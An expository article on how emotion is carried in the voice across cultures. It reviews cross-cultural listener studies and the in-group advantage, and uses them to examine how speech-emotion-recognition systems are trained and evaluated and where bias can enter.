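# Cultural differences in vocal expressions of emotion and the auditing of emotion-recognition systems

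## How voices carry emotion and how machines are trained to recognise it

Speech emotion recognition is the automatic estimation of a person's emotional state from a recording of their voice. It draws on both psychology and machine learning. Psychologists have studied how emotion changes the voice, and how well listeners detect the change, since the early twentieth century. Engineers use recordings that people have labelled with emotions to train emotion-recognition systems, which assign a category such as "angry" or a numerical score to each stretch of speech. Developers have proposed these systems for detecting frustration in callers, for safety systems in cars and for screening patients for depression.

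Suppose a call centre runs an emotion-recognition system on its phone lines. A worker tells a customer, in the worker's usual tone, that a parcel will be two days late. Where the worker grew up, people talk to strangers at a fairly high pitch and in a bright, carrying voice. The speakers on the system's training recordings came from another country and mostly sounded like that when they were angry. The system gives the worker an anger score of 0.8 and alerts the supervisor, though nobody on the call was angry.

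The case is invented. The argument that would make it a typical case has four premises:

1. Expression varies. People from different cultures use partly different acoustic cues for the same emotion.
2. Training data miss the variation, because the recordings and labels cover few cultures.
3. Accuracy therefore falls for people whose culture the data leave out.
4. The fall in accuracy predicts harm when somebody uses the software.

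Each of these premises can be true while the next is false. Cultures might differ in cues that the software barely uses. A system trained on a narrow corpus (a collection of recordings with emotion labels) might still work elsewhere, because anger changes everyone's voice in similar enough ways. And accuracy might fall without making anybody worse off, if no supervisor ever acts on the score. So evidence for the first premise, which most of the psychological research addresses, supports the fourth much less than people tend to assume.

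### From speaker to listener

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of speech, as distinct from its words. Pitch follows the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, which phoneticians call the fundamental frequency. Voice quality, which a listener might describe as rough, thin or bright, depends largely on how sound energy is spread over low and high frequencies. People also express emotion through nonverbal vocalisations, which are sounds without words, such as laughs, sobs and screams. A scream does not have to convey intelligible words, so its acoustic features can vary more widely than those of speech. *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* tested Dutch listeners with Dutch speakers and Chinese listeners with Mandarin speakers, and found that nonverbal vocalisations communicated positive emotions better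 than prosody did. Findings about laughter may therefore not apply to ordinary speech.

In *Vocal communication of emotion*, Scherer (2003) argued for using the lens model, adapted from Egon Brunswik's work on perception, to explain how listeners judge a speaker's emotion. The speaker's emotional arousal changes breathing, the vibration of the vocal folds and the movements of the mouth. These changes leave measurable acoustic traces, which Scherer calls distal cues. The sound may be altered on its way to the listener, for example by a phone line that cuts off the higher frequencies. The listener perceives proximal cues, such as a high pitch or a harsh tone, and infers an emotion from them using what they have learned about how emotional people sound.

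Communication can break down at each step. The emotion may leave no reliable trace in the voice, the trace may get lost on the way to the listener, or the listener may receive it intact and draw the wrong conclusion. Scherer suggests two reasons for this last failure, too little exposure and inaccurate stereotypes. Both are plausible when speaker and listener come from different cultures.

In an early study, Scherer recorded German and American men in simulated jury discussions, collected personality ratings from the men themselves and from people who knew them, and asked strangers to judge the same traits from the voice. The strangers recognised extroversion correctly. They also largely agreed about emotional stability, which they attributed to speakers with resonant, warm, low-pitched voices. But in this sample pitch had no relation to stability. Agreement among listeners is therefore weak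 evidence that they are right, which matters for emotion-recognition software because much of it learns from listeners' judgements.

That study concerned personality. As of 2003, by Scherer's account, nobody had tested a complete lens model for emotion. Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015), in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, did so with 144 portrayals by German-speaking actors and 160 by French-speaking ones. One of their tools, the lens model equation, breaks accuracy into parts. Let $R_e$ be how well the measured cues predict the emotion that the speaker expressed, and $R_s$ how well the same cues predict the listener's judgement. Let $G$ be the correlation between those two predictions; it is high when the listener weighs the cues in the way that speakers produce them. Leaving out a term for whatever the measured cues miss, accuracy is

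$$R_a = G \cdot R_e \cdot R_s$$

With invented values of 0.8 for both $R_e$ and $R_s$ and 0.9 for $G$, accuracy is 0.58. If $G$ falls to 0.5, accuracy drops to 0.32 because the listener is applying the wrong weights, even though the speaker is as expressive as before and the listener as consistent. If cultures differ in their cues, at least part of the difference should appear in $G$.

### What an angry voice sounds like

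The standard reference for the first half of the lens, from emotion to sound, is Banse and Scherer (1996), *Acoustic profiles in vocal emotion expression*. An acoustic profile is the set of measured features that tends to go with one emotion. Banse and Scherer used acted speech, in which speakers are told which emotion to portray. German-speaking actors performed 14 emotions while saying nonsense sentences such as "hät san dig prong nju ven tsi", so the words gave no clue to the emotion. Banse and Scherer measured 29 acoustic features and selected the 16 that best distinguished the emotions. Of these, four concerned pitch, one speech rate, one loudness and ten voice quality.

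Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024), in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, condense the profiles into plain descriptions. In hot anger, the voice is high and bright, with limited pitch fluctuations. In sadness it is quiet and thin, and in boredom it is low, quiet and slow. The description of desperation matches that of hot anger except that the speech is slower. For cold anger, happiness, interest and disgust, the statistical models fitted less well or left the role of the features unclear. The weaker results for cold anger are a problem for anyone who wants to monitor phone calls, where clipped, controlled irritation is presumably more common than shouting.

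These profiles of how emotions sound are also unsettled. Scherer concedes that actors give more intense and more typical performances than people in real situations, and may overdo the obvious cues and miss the subtle ones. Larrouy-Maestri and her co-authors reviewed the English-language literature that cited the 1996 study up to 2021, hoping to update the profiles. They found no consensus on which to base an update, a conclusion they call "unexpected and probably disappointing". Listeners plainly do recognise emotion in voices, but after almost three decades it is still unclear which sounds they rely on, even leaving cultural differences aside.

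### Categories, dimensions and cultures

Banse and Scherer sorted emotions into named categories such as anger and boredom. The main alternative is to place an emotional state on continuous dimensions, usually arousal (how activated the state is) and valence (how pleasant it is). Many engineers add a third dimension, dominance. Hot anger is high in arousal and low in valence, elation is high in both, sadness is low in both, and calm joy is low in arousal and high in valence.

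The voice conveys arousal more clearly than it conveys whether an emotion is pleasant. Tempo, loudness and pitch variation all track arousal, but researchers have had trouble finding any acoustic feature that clearly separates pleasant from unpleasant states. Bänziger and her co-authors confirmed the central role of arousal in both their sets of recordings, although they also found combinations of cues that pointed to particular emotions independently of arousal. A system that works from sound alone is therefore likely to confuse anger with excitement more readily than with sadness, and to mislabel lively speakers as angry more often than subdued ones.

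Culture means the habits and expectations that members of a group learn from one another, including how much feeling to show and to whom. Researchers can rarely measure these directly, so they use stand-ins. Larrouy-Maestri and her co-authors, describing a large analysis of speech corpora, use "culture" to mean the "country and language of the speaker". But a country can contain many cultures, and people in several countries can share a language. Accent, the way a person pronounces a language, is also distinct from culture, because two people with different accents may follow the same rules about showing anger.

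Study designs can partly separate the effects of language and accent from those of cultural norms. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, played English, Mandarin and Hindi speech to Canadian and Chinese listeners, so Hindi was native to neither group. Nordström, Laukka and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion appraisal dimensions inferred from vocal expressions are consistent across cultures*, recruited both actors and listeners by country, in Australia and India, and had each group of listeners judge both groups of actors. For the call-centre worker, the source of a system's errors matters in practice. If the system has trouble with an accent, more recordings of that accent should help, but if it has learned another culture's norms for how a polite person sounds, the labels may need to change too.

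### From recording to score

*Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete system in enough detail to trace how it processes an audio clip.

The input is a recording, generally of a single utterance. The software first rescales the waveform so that every clip has the same average level and the same overall strength, which removes differences in loudness between clips. A raised voice also sounds brighter because more of its energy is at high frequencies, and rescaling doesn't change that.

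Next the system needs a numerical description of the sound. In the older approach, engineers decide in advance what to measure. One standard list, GeMAPS, has 62 parameters covering frequency, energy, spectrum and timing, and a free program called openSMILE computes them. *EmotionAI* (2026) describes the classical approach as a set of spectral measurements fed to a simple classifier. The newer approach starts from a pretrained speech model, a large neural network already trained on a great deal of speech without emotion labels. One such model, wav2vec 2.0, learns by picking out the right content for short stretches of audio hidden from it. *SISER* (2026), which describes a system built on wav2vec 2.0, reports that the model's features do better than hand-picked ones when labelled recordings are scarce, as they nearly always are in this field.

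In Wagner and colleagues' system, the pretrained model first turns the waveform into a list of 512 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Another 12 or 24 layers then revise each list using information from the rest of the clip. Annotators typically give one label to a whole utterance, as *TTS-CtrlNet* (2025) notes, so the system averages the lists over time into a single list. Two small final layers convert this average into scores between 0 and 1 for arousal, dominance and valence. A system that sorts speech into emotion categories instead produces one score per emotion and reports the emotion with the highest score.

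The final layers are not yet trained to recognise emotion, so they have to learn from labelled recordings. Labels can record either the emotion a speaker was asked to express (intended labels) or the emotion listeners say they hear (perceived labels). Wagner and colleagues used 62 hours of MSP-Podcast, a corpus of podcast excerpts with perceived labels, for training. *Sentiment-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition pre-training for enhanced Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) explains that crowd workers rate each excerpt on seven-point scales, and the average of their ratings is treated as the correct answer. During training, the software repeatedly compares its scores with these averages and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the difference. Wagner and colleagues ran through the recordings five times.

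In terms of the lens model, the system takes the listener's place, and its training labels determine what it learns. A system trained on intended labels learns how actors portray emotions, while one trained on perceived labels learns to reproduce the raters' inferences, including their stereotypes. If Scherer's strangers had labelled a corpus for emotional stability, a system trained on it could have matched their ratings closely and still been wrong about the speakers.

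"Training data" here also means two things, a small labelled corpus and the unlabelled speech used to pretrain a model, and the second premise could be true of one and false of the other. The pretraining data can be enormous. Among the models that Wagner and colleagues compared, some were pretrained only on English audiobooks and one on more than 400,000 hours of speech in many languages. Such broad pretraining might help a system cope with an unfamiliar accent, but the system cannot learn from it what people with that accent sound like when they are angry.

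Wagner and colleagues also found that pretrained models greatly improved the prediction of valence, the dimension that sound conveys poorly, but made almost no difference to arousal and dominance. Valence improved because the models, though nominally trained on tone of voice, had implicitly learned to use the words as well. They note that information from words may be limited to a single language, whereas tone of voice could generalise across languages. If so, valence predictions should worsen more than arousal predictions when a system is used on a language missing from its labelled data.

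### Measuring accuracy

For categories, the obvious measure is the share of clips that the system gets right, but it rewards guessing the commonest label. IEMOCAP, a widely used corpus of acted dialogues, has in its usual four-category form 1,103 angry, 1,636 happy, 1,084 sad and 1,708 neutral utterances. A program that answers "neutral" every time gets 31% of them right. Researchers therefore prefer unweighted average recall (UAR), which takes the share of clips correctly recognised within each category and averages those shares:

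$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories, $n_k$ the number of clips in category $k$, and $c_k$ the number of those that the system recognised. The always-neutral program scores 100% on one category and zero on three, so its UAR is 25%, the same as chance. UAR also doesn't take into account which wrong label the system chose. If the system mislabels a hundred neutral clips, UAR drops by the same amount whether it labels them sad or angry, but only the angry label sends an alert to the worker's supervisor.

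For dimensions the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). With $a$ for the labels and $b$ for the system's scores,

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,s_{ab}}{s_a^2+s_b^2+(\bar{a}-\bar{b})^2}$$

where a bar marks a mean, $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ are the two variances and $s_{ab}$ is the covariance. A CCC of 1 requires every score to equal its label. Ordinary correlation only requires the scores to rise and fall in step with the labels, on a straight line. Four clips with invented arousal ratings show the difference:

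| | Listeners' rating | Exact system | Scores 0.2 too high | Spread halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Clip 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Clip 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Clip 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CCC | | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

In the column with the constant offset, the variances and the covariance are all 0.05 (averaging over the four clips) and the means differ by 0.2, so CCC is 0.10 / (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04), or 0.71. The offset does not change the correlation. One would expect this sort of error if a group's everyday speech resembles the excited speech of the people in the training data. The system still ranks each speaker's calls correctly but scores them all too high, so clip 3 now wrongly triggers an alert set at 0.7.

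CCC also depends on how varied the clips are. If listeners rated four clips 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, adding the same 0.2 to each score lowers CCC to 0.38, although the errors are as large as before. A lower CCC on one country's recordings than on another's may therefore mean only that the first country's recordings are less varied.

Emotion-recognition systems achieve only moderate scores even before any loss from a change of culture. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used spontaneous speech and drew a record number of entrants, and singles out combinations of audio and text models as effective. One entry, described in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), averaged a CCC of 0.61 over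 the emotional dimensions. For emotion categories, Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*, reached a macro F1 of 39.8%. Macro F1 averages over categories, as UAR does, but also penalises a system for applying a label too freely.

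## What people recognise in voices from other cultures

Psychologists who call vocal emotion universal can mean three different things. The first is above-chance recognition, which means that listeners anywhere identify the emotion in a foreign voice more often than they would by guessing. The second is equal recognition, which means that listeners do this equally well wherever the speaker comes from. The third is shared production, which means that people everywhere change their voices in the same way when they feel the same emotion.

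Above-chance recognition is the easiest to show. Researchers need a guessing rate they can calculate and listeners who have had little chance to learn the speakers' style from films or travel. With five labels to choose from, guessing is right 20% of the time, so a group that gets 35% right is above chance even though it is wrong about most of the clips.

To show equal recognition, researchers need each group of listeners to judge each group of speakers, including their own. Suppose Indonesians score lower than Germans on German voices. German anger may sound unfamiliar to them, or they may be less used to psychological tests, in which case they would score lower on Indonesian voices too. Researchers need recordings from both countries to tell these explanations apart.

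Listeners' scores can't establish that speakers in different cultures express an emotion in the same way. Suppose angry people speak louder and at a higher pitch in one country, and louder and more slowly in another. Listeners in each country could recognise the other's anger from loudness alone, although the two groups of speakers share only one of their two cues. Good scores by foreign listeners therefore don't refute the premise that expression varies between cultures.

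### German voices in nine countries

In *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001) played German recordings to listeners in nine countries. Four professional radio actors, two men and two women, made the recordings in a Cologne studio. They acted out short scenarios, such as the death of a loved one, that people in many countries had earlier reported as causing the emotion being portrayed. The actors spoke nonsense words ("Fee gott laish jonkill gosterr"), which a phonetician had put together from syllables of six European languages.

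The actors produced 80 emotional clips and 8 neutral ones. Before anyone abroad heard them, 29 students at the University of Giessen in Germany rated every clip on five emotion scales, and the researchers kept the clips in which the students heard the intended emotion and little else. The disgust clips did so badly in these ratings that the researchers dropped that emotion. Thirty clips remained: eight sad, seven angry, six joyful, five fearful and four neutral.

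The listeners were 428 students. For each clip, they chose in their own language among the four emotions and "neutral", so guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Listeners | Neutral | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 88 | 79 | 74 | 48 | 80 | 74 |
| Switzerland (French-speaking) | 71 | 79 | 70 | 55 | 71 | 69 |
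| Great Britain | 67 | 83 | 70 | 40 | 82 | 68 |
| Netherlands | 77 | 86 | 65 | 45 | 69 | 68 |
| United States | 66 | 80 | 72 | 46 | 73 | 68 |
| Italy | 81 | 72 | 77 | 39 | 68 | 67 |
| France | 70 | 69 | 71 | 51 | 67 | 66 |
| Spain | 69 | 73 | 65 | 30 | 71 | 62 |
| Indonesia | 70 | 64 | 38 | 28 | 58 | 52 |
| All countries | 73 | 76 | 66 | 42 | 71 | 66 |

Every group, including the Indonesians, did far better than chance. Listeners in different countries also made much the same mistakes. When Scherer and colleagues compared the wrong answers of each pair of countries, the correlations averaged 0.85. Joy was the hardest emotion to recognise in all nine countries, and most listeners heard three of the six joyful clips as neutral.

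The similarity is weaker than that average suggests. German listeners recognised fear 74% of the time and mostly mistook it for sadness otherwise. Indonesian listeners recognised it 38% of the time, mistaking it for sadness 33% of the time and for joy 21%. They also judged neutral clips to be angry 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the Germans. This kind of error would get the call-centre worker into trouble. But there were only four neutral clips, and listeners across all countries judged one of them angry 31% of the time, so one actor's delivery can change the anger rate for neutral clips a lot.

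Culture probably does not explain all of the 22-point gap between Germany and Indonesia. German students chose the clips, so the test could include clips that confused Indonesians but not clips that only Indonesians would have understood. The two groups' scores also depend heavily on which clips they happened to hear. Across all listeners, accuracy on the seven angry clips ranged from 42% to 94%, a far wider range than the one between countries.

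Scherer and colleagues found that accuracy was lower among listeners whose language was less like German. English and Dutch speakers did better than Italian, French and Spanish speakers, and speakers of Indonesian, the only language from outside the Indo-European family, came last. The French-speaking Swiss broke the pattern by coming second, which the researchers attributed to compulsory German lessons and daily contact with the language. However, the differences among the Western countries were too small to be statistically reliable. Indonesia was the only country outside Europe and the United States, so the study's evidence about listeners beyond the West comes entirely from 38 students in Jakarta, who may have been less familiar with this sort of test or have received a less exact translation of the instructions.

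The students may also have learned from the media what Western emotion sounds like. Scherer and colleagues doubt this because few people abroad hear German radio actors, and because Germany dubs foreign films, so the actors themselves grew up hearing other Germans. They concede, however, that learning could explain the agreement between countries. They also say that they could not conclude whether people in different cultures express emotion with the same vocal patterns, because all their speakers came from one culture.

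### The Himba and the sound of a scream

Testing listeners with little exposure to Western media would remove much of this doubt. Two research groups tested such listeners among the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia. Both used nonverbal vocalisations instead of speech, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*Universal vocal signals of emotion* (Sauter, Eisner and colleagues, 2009) describes an early version of the work, with 29 Himba and 25 British listeners. Each listener heard short recorded stories in which someone feels an emotion, for example a person who is very sad because a relative has died. After each story, the experimenters asked how the person was feeling, to make sure that the listener had understood. Then they played two sounds by English speakers, such as a sob and a laugh, and asked which one the person would make. Each listener did this four times for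 each of nine emotions.

The British listeners beat the guessing rate of 50% on all nine emotions. The Himba beat it on six: amusement, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. They did not reliably recognise the English sounds for achievement, relief and sensual pleasure. Sauter and colleagues concluded that a small set of basic emotions has vocal signals that all humans share, while most positive emotions have signals that people learn within their own group.

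The full study, *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations* (Sauter, Eisner and colleagues, 2010), added sounds from Himba speakers to test recognition in both directions. According to the textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, British listeners matched the Himba sounds to the right stories for all nine emotions. Himba listeners again recognised six emotions from the English sounds. They recognised eight from Himba voices, missing only relief, so a failure to recognise relief in foreign voices need not be due to the voices being foreign.

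Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, suspected that the stories and the choice between two sounds explained much of the earlier results. In their first experiment, they removed both. They played vocalisations by English speakers to 24 Himba and 24 visitors at a science museum in Boston, and asked what emotion each speaker was feeling. Two coders, who did not know which group an answer came from, decided whether it fitted the intended emotion.

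The Americans named every emotion at rates above chance. The Himba did so only for laughter, where 79% of their answers matched the intended emotion, compared with 69% of the Americans'. The Himba called screams fearful fairly often, but they called many other sounds fearful too, so some of these matches would occur by chance. For the seven other emotions, fewer than 5% of their answers matched.

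Himba listeners often named an action instead. They would say that someone was screaming where an American would say that someone was afraid. Himba answers included something other than a mental state on 69% of trials, compared with 12% for American answers. The experimenters then prompted for a feeling and usually got one, so reluctance to talk about feelings cannot explain the whole difference. But the scoring is severe, because someone who knows what a sob means in daily life and calls it crying gets no credit unless they add a suitable emotion word.

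The coders also checked whether the answers at least had the right valence or arousal. Valence was right in 50% of Himba answers and 75% of American ones, and arousal in 37% and 73%. The arousal result is odd, because arousal is usually what the voice conveys best. Gendron and colleagues suggest that posed sounds may differ acoustically from spontaneous ones, in which pitch and loudness follow arousal more closely.

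### How the answer format changes the result

For their second experiment, Gendron and colleagues went back to stories and pairs of sounds, with 37 other Himba listeners. This time they controlled what the wrong sound had in common with the right one. For a story about anger, where the right answer is a growl, the possibilities were these:

| Wrong sound | What it shares with anger | Could valence alone give the answer? | Did the Himba beat chance? |
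|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Valence and arousal | No | No |
| Sadness | Valence | No | No |
| Triumph | Arousal | Yes | Yes (61%) |
| Relief | Neither | Yes | No |

Gendron and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the Himba perceived whether a sound was pleasant, but not which emotion it expressed. The same distinction matters for the earlier study, where two of the four wrong sounds for each emotion had the same valence as the right one and two had the opposite valence. A listener who could only tell pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones would get the opposite-valence pairs right and guess correctly on about half of the others, scoring about 75%. A score well above 50% therefore does not by itself prove that listeners recognised anger or fear.

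One result weakens the second experiment, though. The Himba did no better than guess when choosing between a growl and a sigh of relief, which should have been the easiest pairing because the sounds differ in both valence and arousal. Gendron and colleagues admit that they did not expect this. Over the whole experiment, the Himba were right 56% of the time when the target was negative and 47% when it was positive, which is close to chance. The scores could be this low because the sounds meant little to these listeners, or because the listeners had not quite followed the stories.

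Sauter and her co-authors made roughly this objection in *Emotional vocalizations are recognized across cultures regardless of the valence of distractors* (2015). They reanalysed their own data and found that valence could not account for the Himba's success. They gave two reasons why the newer experiment might have failed to repeat that result. The newer experiment included the sounds of triumph, pleasure and relief, which they had never claimed to be universal, and it did not properly check that listeners understood the stories. In their own study, listeners could replay a story until they "could explain the intended emotion in their own words".

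The objection about positive sounds matters little, since the second experiment gives the same pattern when only the negative emotions are counted. The dispute over the check is harder to settle. Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2018), in *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task*, argue that the check may have taught the Himba the Western emotion concepts the test was meant to detect. The earlier study also ran all the trials for one emotion together, so a listener who had just talked through sadness then heard a sob in every pair. The criticism is fair, but without the check, an experimenter cannot tell a listener who doesn't recognise a growl from one who has misunderstood the story, so each side has a reason to distrust the other's result.

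Hoemann and colleagues then tested how well listeners could do with the help of the task format alone. They made up sounds for six emotion categories from languages other than English, none of them considered universal, and followed the usual procedure, in which listeners hear a story and then choose between sounds. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Chinese listeners and Americans all picked the intended sound more often than chance. If people can "recognise" made-up signals for emotions that their own culture doesn't single out, then beating chance in this task is poor evidence of an inborn signal. A listener who hears a story about anger and must choose between a shout and a laugh can get the answer just by ruling out the laugh.

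This forced-choice objection applies to label lists as well as pairs of sounds. Scherer and colleagues had tried to answer it in 2001 by arguing that if their listeners had worked by elimination, joy should have been easy to recognise because it was the only positive emotion on the list, yet it was the hardest. Their argument is unconvincing because speech doesn't convey valence well, and listeners who can't hear valence can't use it to rule out labels.

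The objection limits what we can conclude from a score above chance, but it does not show that listeners recognise nothing. It matters less for software than for theories of human nature, because an emotion-recognition system that sorts clips into four categories always chooses from a list. Human scores on the same kind of task are therefore the natural comparison.

### More countries and more emotions

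One way to meet the objection is to make elimination harder. In *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2013) recorded nonverbal vocalisations by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, and played them to Swedish listeners. The listeners judged positive and negative sounds in separate experiments, each with nine labels of the same valence, so telling pleasant from unpleasant did not help them choose a label. They got 39% of the positive sounds and 45% of the negative ones right, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

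The Swedes must have heard something more specific than arousal. A listener who could only sort the nine negative labels into a livelier half and a quieter half, and then guessed within the right half, would score a little over 20%, and the Swedes scored about twice that. They did best with relief (70%), disgust (63%), anger and fear (both 57%), and worst with pride, shame, guilt and affection (all 20 to 22%). Their success with relief is striking because the Himba failed to recognise it even in Himba voices.

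Cordaro, Keltner and colleagues (2016) tested 17 emotions with listeners in ten industrialised countries and a remote village in Bhutan. As in the first Himba study, listeners matched vocalisations to stories. The tables that *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces contain 170 combinations of country and emotion, and listeners beat chance in 167 of them. The exceptions were desire for food and sympathy in South Korea, and surprise in India. The effect sizes beside the percentages fit a guessing rate of about 25%, which suggests that listeners chose among four sounds. That makes it harder to find the answer by elimination than a choice between two. The Bhutanese villagers beat chance on all 17 emotions, though only narrowly on relief.

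The sounds came from native English speakers, but American listeners did not recognise them best. Polish listeners got 87% of the positive sounds and 89% of the negative ones right, and Pakistani listeners 85% and 81%, compared with 83% and 79% for the Americans. South Koreans got 64% of the positive sounds right. Foreign listeners evidently don't always do worse, and knowing only that listeners are foreign is not enough to predict who will. But Cosme, Tavares and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition* that it is unclear which English-speaking culture the speakers belonged to, so it is also unclear which listeners, if any, were hearing voices from their own culture.

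These sounds were all nonverbal, but call-centre software has to work on speech. In a study of speech, Cowen and colleagues (2019) had listeners in India and the United States judge short clips by speakers from five countries, who had tried to express particular emotions through tone of voice. *The expression of awe*, a review of research on that emotion, reports that listeners in both countries reliably identified 12 emotions, including awe. This extends above-chance recognition in speech well beyond the four emotions of the 2001 study. Indians and Americans also largely agreed on which clips expressed awe, but this agreement, like that among Scherer's strangers, doesn't show that the listeners were right.

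### Which kind of universality survives

People can recognise a limited set of emotions in voices from other cultures at rates above chance. The evidence is strongest for laughter, which the Himba recognised with and without a list of answers. For anger, disgust, fear and sadness, the evidence from students in many countries is solid, but it comes from tasks that offer a set of answers, and the evidence from isolated communities is still disputed. The evidence for guilt, shame, pride and affection is much weaker.

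Listeners from different cultures do not recognise emotions in voices equally well. The gap between Germans and Indonesians could be partly an effect of schooling or language, but Cosme and colleagues found a large gap after matching their listeners on both. They played recordings of acted Portuguese vocalisations to 32 students from Portugal and 33 from Guinea-Bissau, a former Portuguese colony where Portuguese is the official language. Nearly all were studying biomedical subjects at university. The students from Guinea-Bissau were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate. If scores follow a bell curve, the average listener from Guinea-Bissau did worse than about 97% of the Portuguese.

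Because all the speakers were Portuguese, we cannot tell from this result alone whether the gap came from unfamiliar voices or from a general difference in test performance. The 2010 Himba study used both English and Himba speakers. According to Cosme and colleagues, the English listeners did better than the Himba listeners with both sets of voices, but each group did relatively better with voices from its own culture. Psychologists call this pattern the in-group advantage.

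Accuracy can vary just as much with the speaker. In the experiments by Laukka and colleagues, Swedish listeners recognised anger in 88% of their judgements of angry American voices, but in only 46% for Singaporean, 42% for Indian and 38% for Kenyan voices. They mistook Kenyan anger for contempt 30% of the time. Each country supplied between five and eight angry clips, and Laukka and colleagues warn that some actors may simply have been better than others. Still, the overall figure of 57% for anger is a poor guide to how often the Swedes recognised it in Kenyan voices.

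None of these experiments tested whether speakers in different cultures express emotion in the same way. Listeners' success shows that speakers share some usable cues, but not which ones or how many others differ. The review *Vocal communication across cultures* suggests that the differences have limits, since a frown is unlikely ever to serve as a smile. It also notes that researchers have concentrated on perception, and almost none have closely compared the acoustics of vocal emotion as people in different cultures produce it.

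## Why listeners do better with voices from their own culture

To measure the in-group advantage, researchers use a crossed design, in which listeners from each culture judge speakers from each culture, as in the 2010 Himba study. This lets them separate the advantage from differences in how good the listeners are at the test and how clearly the speakers express themselves.

### A crossed experiment with Dutch and Korean voices

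For *When speech becomes emotional*, Liang (2025) ran such an experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea. Eight actors from each country spoke the same meaningless sentence, "nuto hom sepikang", to portray joy, pride, tenderness, relief, anger, fear, sadness and irritation. Both languages have very similar versions of its sounds, so unfamiliar vowels and consonants would not put foreign listeners off. The listeners were 31 Dutch and 24 Korean students, none of whom knew the other language. For each clip they chose one of the eight emotions or "neutral", so guessing would be right 11% of the time. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

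| | Dutch listeners | Korean listeners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch speakers | 47 | 36 | 41.5 |
| Korean speakers | 38 | 43 | 40.5 |
| Average | 42.5 | 39.5 | 41 |

Listeners scored an average of 45% (47% and 43%) when they shared the speaker's culture and 37% (38% and 36%) when they didn't. The difference, 8 percentage points, is the in-group advantage.

To see why this calculation works, suppose that each score is a sum of parts. Let $s$ be how clear a group of speakers is, $l$ how good a group of listeners is, and $d$ the extra accuracy when the two share a culture. With $D$ for Dutch and $K$ for Korean, the same-culture average minus the other-culture average is

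$$\frac{(s_D+l_D+d)+(s_K+l_K+d)}{2}-\frac{(s_K+l_D)+(s_D+l_K)}{2}=d$$

Every $s$ and every $l$ appears once on each side of the minus sign, so they cancel.

A one-way comparison, which uses voices from only one culture, mixes the own-culture advantage with any difference in the listeners' overall accuracy. If Liang had used only the Dutch recordings, the Dutch listeners would have scored 11 points higher than the Korean listeners, because their 3-point lead in overall accuracy would have been added to the true advantage of 8 points. With only the Korean recordings, the Korean listeners would have led by 5 points, because the same 3 points would have been subtracted from the 8. The experiments that used only German or only Portuguese voices have this problem.

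A crossed design also controls for some quirks of procedure. Everyone in Liang's experiment heard the Korean recordings first, so everyone had more practice by the time they heard the Dutch ones. Practice would raise both groups' scores on Dutch voices, just as clearer Dutch speakers would, so its effect cancels out in the same way.

Liang's team started with four versions of each portrayal and kept the two that listeners from the actor's own country recognised best. This selection favours listeners from the speakers' own culture, as it did in the nine-country study of German voices, so the 8-point advantage is probably somewhat larger than it would be with randomly chosen recordings.

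### How widespread the advantage is

Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) brought the in-group advantage to wide attention with *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined many studies of faces and voices. They found that people recognised emotions across cultures better than chance, and did better still when the person expressing the emotion belonged to their own national, ethnic or regional group.

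Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, objected that most of the evidence could not show an in-group advantage. Of the 97 studies, 66 had shown a single set of expressions to several groups and 7 had shown several sets to a single group. Only 21 were crossed, with each group judging every set. He also said the expressions from the two cultures had to be physically equivalent. He pointed to his own experiments, in which American and Japanese judges saw photographs of Caucasian and Japanese people moving exactly the same facial muscles. The Americans were more accurate on most emotions whoever was in the picture, so there was no in-group advantage.

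Matsumoto is right about one-way designs, but his demand for photographs without cultural differences in expression is harder to accept. If the own-group advantage comes from those differences, it shouldn't appear when they are removed. His experiments count against the idea that people read their own group's faces better regardless of the expressions on them, but they can't show whether Japanese and Americans express emotions differently.

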